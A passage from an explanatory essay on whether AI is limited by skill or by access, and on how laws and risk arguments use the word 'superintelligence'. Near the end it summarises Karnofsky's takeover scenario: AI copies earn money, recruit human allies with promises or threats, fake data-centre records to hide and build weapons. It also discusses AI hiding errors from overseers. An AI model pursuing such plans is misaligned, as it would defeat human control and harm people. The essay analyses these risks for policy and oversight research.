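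This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. It does not refute the prediction, because the human persuaders were not trained. Also, quiz takers who trusted a stranger about a trivia question risked only a small bonus, which is very different from giving up their savings or their vote.

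Participants in both studies had also agreed to listen to the model, whereas outside an experiment most people close an unwanted message after a few seconds. An AI that argues better than any politician may therefore have less influence than a mediocre politician with a television audience. However, more than a billion people already talk to AI systems by choice.

### Running a shop

Running a business tests several social skills at once, and the AI has to deal with the results of its own decisions. In 2025 Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model could search for suppliers, set prices and write to customers, while people stocked the shelves. The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, the model replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It also sold metal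 cubes below cost, and customers talked it into discounts.

The shop lost money mainly because the model lacked commercial judgement, particularly the ability to say no. The model already had access to money, goods and willing customers. Later in 2025, Anthropic repeated the experiment with newer models, better tools and stricter procedures, such as checking costs before quoting a price. The shop mostly stopped making losses. Because all three things changed together, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from greater intelligence. Procedures such as checklists can improve a human shopkeeper's results without making the shopkeeper more intelligent.

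These models are now more than a year old. In both trials the customers were mostly Anthropic's own staff, although the second expanded the business from San Francisco to New York and London. A persuasive test would randomly assign different models and human managers to shops with the same starting money. Profits depend partly on luck, so the test would need many shops to show which managers were better.

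### Whether prediction has a ceiling

Anyone who wants to steer events has to predict what different actions will lead to. If human forecasters were already close to the limit of what anyone can predict, greater intelligence would give a machine little advantage. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares human forecasters with bots. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson reported that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August 2026, a statistical tie. The gap was about as small in spring 2026, but a year before that the professionals had led by 20 points.

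The bots drew level very quickly, but two seasons are too few to show whether both teams have reached a ceiling or the bots are about to move ahead.

A common way to measure a forecast's error is to square the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose many events each have a 70% chance, given everything the forecaster knows. Always forecasting 70% gives an average error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, which is the ceiling on accuracy with that information. Always forecasting 60% gives 0.22, so even a perfect forecaster with the same information would do only slightly better.

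But the 70% depends on the forecaster's information as well as the world. Suppose a better analyst notices that half of these events have a 95% chance and the other half 45%. The average is still 70%, but her error falls to about 0.15 because she saw a difference that the others had missed. More intelligence can raise the ceiling on accuracy in this way until the available information contains no more unnoticed differences, after which only new information helps.

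Control requires more than accurate forecasting. A bot that forecasts an election perfectly cannot influence the result unless it can campaign, spend money or persuade someone else to do so.

### How AI systems get access

The distinction between skill and access separates cases that look alike from outside.

| Case | What the system had | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Putting laundry in a simulated washing machine | A body, practice and permission | Skill in handling cloth |
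| Lifting the cooking pot | Arms strong and precise enough | Knowledge of where to hold it |
| Running Anthropic's shop in 2025 | Money, stock and customers | Commercial judgement |
| Prescribing in Utah before the rules changed | Medical knowledge | Legal authority |
| Driving on Californian freeways since November 2026 | A good injury record | Skill at closures, and then permission |

The obstacle in the Utah case was the only one that a signature could remove. In the California case, a regulator withdrew access because of a gap in skill, which shows how skill and access interact.

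Companies are now granting AI systems extensive access. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI had opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. The agents can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts a user connects. Users connect these accounts themselves to save time, so the agents did not have to outwit anyone to get access. This access is limited, since an agent can spend only what its user has and the user can disconnect it. But across many users, even small permissions add up to access to a lot of money and correspondence.

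Access to robot bodies is growing more slowly. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) describes an agreement to put up to 1,000 humanoids in warehouses over four years, if trials succeed. Somebody has to build, deliver and repair each robot, whereas a web service can give a million users an agent on the same day. In the short run, the number of robots already in use may matter more than the number being added. *Robot-Use Agents* suggests that AI agents may soon be able to use any physical robot or internet-connected device as they already use digital tools. It adds that slow responses and doubtful reliability still limit such agents, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

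Access can matter more than skill. Suppose a medical AI handles 90% of cases correctly but has permission to treat only 10% of patients. It then treats 9% of all patients correctly. Making it perfect would raise this to 10%, while doubling its permissions would raise it to 18%. But the robot that cannot load a washing machine is limited by skill, so giving it a thousand more bodies would not help.

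### How much of the gap more intelligence would close

Playground gives the best available estimate for robots. Across 21 language models, those that scored higher on coding tests also tended to control robots better, with a rank correlation of 0.81. The models control robots by writing code, so this suggests that a more capable model usually gains physical skill without anyone aiming for it.

The newest leaders break this pattern. In Playground's index, every 400 points multiply a model's odds of outscoring a rival by ten.

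| Change of model | Coding tests (average percentile) | Gain in robot index | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon | 64 to 84 | 70 points | 1.5 times |
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | 79 to 86 | 317 points | 6.2 times |

The Gemini models improved far more at coding than at controlling robots. Even after allowing for coding and a general intelligence index, GPT-6.2 Astra rated 362 points higher at robot control than earlier models would predict, which means about eight times the odds of winning a comparison. Playground believes that developers trained the newest models specifically for robots, though public results cannot confirm this. Alternatively, percentiles may understate progress near the top of the coding tests. If Playground is right, general ability brought robot control to a useful level, and training aimed at the physical world produced most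 of the latest improvement.

The persuasion experiments support the same conclusion, since specific training and instructions increased persuasion more than a tenfold increase in compute did. So more intelligence should close most of the gap where a system fails because it does not know what to do, as with the pot or the connection to the robot dog. It should close less of the gap in dexterity, at least until a system can get enough practice of its own. More intelligence does not directly give a system more access, but people will be eager to hand over their accounts to a system that works well, and a system that persuades well could ask for them.

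A cleaner test would change only the model's general ability, keep the robot, controller and robot training the same, and set tasks that none of the models had practised. If success rose steadily with general ability, even for laundry, intelligence would explain the improvement. If success levelled off until someone added demonstrations, what the models had lacked would be physical experience. An equivalent trial for persuasion would test models against professional negotiators or salespeople, with participants who could lose something they valued. Researchers would check months later what participants had done, not only what they said they believed. In forecasting, bots would have to clearly outperform professionals who had the same information.

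## Whether laws and risk arguments need the concept of superintelligence

Lawmakers and campaigners now use the word "superintelligence" in proposals to restrict what companies may build. A philosopher can leave borderline cases open, but an inspector has to decide whether a rule applies to the system a company is training. The best-known petition on the subject would have nothing to prohibit without the word, but a leading US bill would impose the same duties on companies with or without it.

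### Definitions in a petition, a bill and a draft treaty

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that companies can do it safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Prince Harry, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). More than 71,000 people have signed. The statement's introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

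The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* is a bill by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, still listed it as a proposal in February 2026. Under the bill, an artificial superintelligence must have three characteristics, or be easy to modify to have them. It can work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives, it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains, and it might be able to change itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control.

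A November 2025 draft treaty by researchers at MIRI would instead prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, so inspectors would count operations rather than judge intelligence.

| Rule | Could an inspector tell whether a system falls under it? | Does it assume that compute is what matters? |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's proposed ban | Perhaps for a finished system, but not for one in training | No |
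| U.S. Senate bill's definition of superintelligence | Only in part, because the third characteristic is a prediction | No |
| The same bill's duties for developers | Yes, from chips and records | Yes |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Yes, if inspectors can find the chips | Mostly, though it also restricts research |

The petition's definition is easiest to apply to a system that already exists. If a machine beat the leading experts in every field, few people would dispute that it qualified. But a ban on *development* has to stop a company before it has such a machine, when inspectors can see only chips, code and a partly trained model. Nobody can reliably predict the finished system's abilities from these. The petition can leave this problem to whoever drafts the law, who would need a measurable substitute for superintelligence.

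The Senate bill sets a much lower standard than the petition. A system that merely matched humans in just over half of all domains would meet the second condition, which is closer to the usual meaning of AGI. The third condition concerns danger, so a machine that surpassed everyone at everything but could not modify itself would not count. Allowing for easy modifications is sensible, since a different setup alone sharply raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. But an inspector would then have to consider setups that nobody has tried.

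These difficulties matter less than they seem to, because no company's duties under the bill depend on how superintelligence is defined. The bill applies to anyone who develops a system trained with more than 10^26 operations. These developers would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that refused, or released a system without complying, would pay at least $1 million a day. Superintelligence matters only to the programme's own tasks, such as helping Congress judge whether AI systems could reach it. If it seemed likely to arise, officials would also propose responses, possibly including nationalisation. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) praises the bill because it would keep the government informed about a rapidly changing field.

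### What a compute limit measures

An inspector can check a compute limit with arithmetic. Suppose a company has 30,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and training uses 40% of that capacity. Training will pass 10^26 operations after about 96 days. Purchase records, electricity bills and computer logs would help confirm the figure.

The limit becomes less useful as algorithms improve. If better methods cut the compute needed for the same result to a third each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a system that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 1.2 × 10^24 in four years. By the end of the Senate programme's seven years, it would need less than 5 × 10^22. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new threshold, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by resolution.

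MIRI's limit is a hundred times lower, which at the same rate of progress gives a margin of a little over four years. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research that would make training more efficient. Such a low limit also covers many systems that are nowhere near superintelligence. GPT-4, released in 2023, used roughly 20 times as much compute as the limit allows, by outside estimates.

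Training compute also does not measure how many copies of a model a company runs or how long each copy reasons. Two companies with identical models would be on the same side of the limit even if one ran a thousand copies and the other ran a hundred million.

A government could instead regulate whichever systems are ahead of the others. Fortune reported in June 2026 that President Donald Trump had signed an order for voluntary government vetting of "the most advanced AI systems" for up to a month before release. If "most advanced" means ahead of other current systems, officials only need to rank them. But a model covered by the order in 2026 would no longer be covered in 2028, although it could cause just as much harm.

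### When all AI is "Super Intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. A few days earlier, Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, had described the president's rebranding as using "an existing term of art". The order did not change the law. According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), it uses the existing statutory definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. Email spam filters fit this definition, so the federal term "Super Intelligence" now includes them.

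In American politics, the word can therefore mean either AI in general, including spam filters, or a technology that may not exist yet. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* says that "America is in a race" for Super Intelligence, but also describes data centres that already power it. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. Sanders means a future technology, but a reader who knows only the federal term could think he wants to ban every AI product in use.

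Dickey warns in *AI by any other name* that organisations will have to manage two vocabularies that refer to the same systems only in some settings. Governor Gavin Newsom has told California's agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence". Giella reports that Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to reserve the new term for systems close to the "high bar" of superintelligence. The order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to propose a statutory definition. If Congress adopted a broad one, anyone drafting a law about machines that far surpass humans would need another word or a definition specific to that law.

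The order has made the word "superintelligence" nearly useless in a legal text that doesn't define it. It has not made the concept incoherent, just as calling every boat a ship would not stop people from recognising an aircraft carrier.

### The risk argument without a superhuman mind

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that AI could overpower humanity without being more intelligent than people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Karnofsky, 2022), he imagines AI systems that can do any job a person could do remotely from a computer. He asks only whether such systems would win if they turned against people, not why they might do so.

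The argument starts from the fact that training a model takes far more compute than running one copy. Suppose, for illustration, that training takes 10^31 operations and a copy uses 10^15 a second. A copy then uses about 3 × 10^22 operations a year, so the training compute could run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky estimates several hundred million, or 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and do research to run more copies on it.

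People could still switch off the servers, so the copies would need somewhere safe. Karnofsky suggests they could recruit human allies through promises or threats, and have them rent property and servers. They could also fake the records at a company's data centre so that the copies there appeared to be doing the company's work. From these places they could develop weapons, build military robots or break into other people's computer systems. He expects companies to make much of this easier by using AI throughout the economy, including to control robots and weapons.

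No step in the argument requires a mind that surpasses the best humans, or even one that matches them at everything. The copies would need to be good at programming, finance, persuasion and engineering, but not at raising children. The argument also does not require settling whether many copies together count as a superintelligence, since they would be equally dangerous either way.

The number of copies is less certain than Karnofsky's estimate suggests. If each copy had to reason a thousand times longer to work at a human level, the compute in the example would run only about 300,000 of them, no more than a large company employs. Their owners would also have to find useful work for them before giving them access to much of the economy.

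Large numbers make secrecy harder, too. If each of 300 million copies had a one-in-a-million chance of exposing the plot in a given year, people would get about 300 warnings that year. Karnofsky expects warnings but doubts they would be enough. He compares the situation to a revolution, in which people avoid hopeless isolated attacks until they see a chance to win together. In his scenario, scattered incidents do not persuade the whole world to stop using AI. His argument therefore depends on people failing to act on what they see, which is a claim about governments and companies as much as about machines. Narayanan and Kapoor, who want to limit AI's power rather than its capability, could accept most of his reasoning and conclude that people should block the steps that give the copies money, servers and weapons.

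### Arguments that need superhuman ability

Karnofsky contrasts this case with Bostrom's, in which one system gains "cognitive superpowers". It makes plans that no human could imagine, never attempts a takeover that people might detect, and invents weapons that are cheap and quick to build but can defeat any army. Human-level ability would not be enough here, because a single system that starts with few resources and no allies has to be better than its opponents at strategy, technology and hiding. But it needs to surpass people only at those things, not in virtually all domains.

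Arguments that humans could not check an AI's work also depend on the AI having some kind of superhuman ability. Volume alone can make checking slow. A person who read 1,000 lines a day would need more than 46 years to get through a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis. More readers or a proof-checking program can deal with volume, but they can't help if nobody knows what a correct answer looks like. For example, an AI might propose a new financial system, and the best economists might be unable to tell whether it would cause a crash in ten years. The AI would have to be better than its overseers at economics for this to happen, but not at unrelated tasks such as surgery.

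People may still be able to oversee a machine that is better than they are, because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. A teacher, for example, can mark an essay that she could not have written. Oversight fails only if the machine is so far ahead that people can no longer recognise its mistakes or tricks. In a passage that Giella quotes, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, makes an argument of this kind when he doubts that humanity could control a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". That figure has no meaning without a scale, but Wang's conclusion does depend on a large gap, because a machine that was only slightly better than people in every field might be fairly easy to check.

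Researchers could test how well people can oversee a model by having it insert hidden errors in its work and measuring what share the overseers find. If people with the best available tools caught 99% of the errors from one model and 60% from its successor, this would show a loss of oversight without requiring a general scale of intelligence. The result would apply only to the kind of work tested, and a model might hide its errors less carefully in a test than in real use.

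### Replacing the word with named abilities

Many of these arguments depend on particular abilities, which suggests that rules should name them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 did this for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model reached the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it could give novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. An inspector can test this by comparing what novices achieve with and without the model, stopping the test at a safe point.

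Thresholds for specific capabilities can also apply much earlier than a rule about superintelligence. A system that helps people make a virus is dangerous even if it cannot load a washing machine or run a shop. A law that covered only machines that surpass humans in virtually all domains would not apply to it.

The main objection to relying on a list of specific abilities is that people list the ones they already worry about. Karnofsky (2025) argues in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* that AI no longer has stable, well-understood limitations, and that many risks that have not yet appeared could emerge quickly. Even a known ability can be dropped from a list. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion, but the 2025 version left it to other company policies. Separate thresholds can also miss combinations of abilities. A system just below the limits for hacking, fraud and persuasion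 would pass every test, but a plan that used all three might still succeed.

Listing behaviours instead of abilities helps a little. The U.S. Senate bill would have officials estimate how likely each system is to deceive its operators, hide its capabilities or resist being shut down, whatever skills it uses. But the bill's list of loss-of-control scenarios also includes any behaviour contrary to a system's instructions, which, read literally, covers a chatbot that replies in French when asked for English.

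The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how a law can use both a general rule and a list. It bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, and separately lists particular chemicals for inspectors to monitor. The general ban covered the nerve agent that nearly killed Sergei Skripal in England in 2018, even though that agent was not on the list. Governments added related chemicals to the list the following year.

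An AI law could similarly set thresholds for known dangers and add a general rule for the rest. The general rule would be harder to apply than the chemical one, which depends on intent. A court can find evidence of what a person intended, but an unlisted ability may remain unknown until a system uses it. The rule could cover any system that its developer cannot show to be controllable, without mentioning superintelligence. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, much as the Future of Life Institute's petition would. The rule would apply to Karnofsky's human-level copies as well as to a single superhuman mind.
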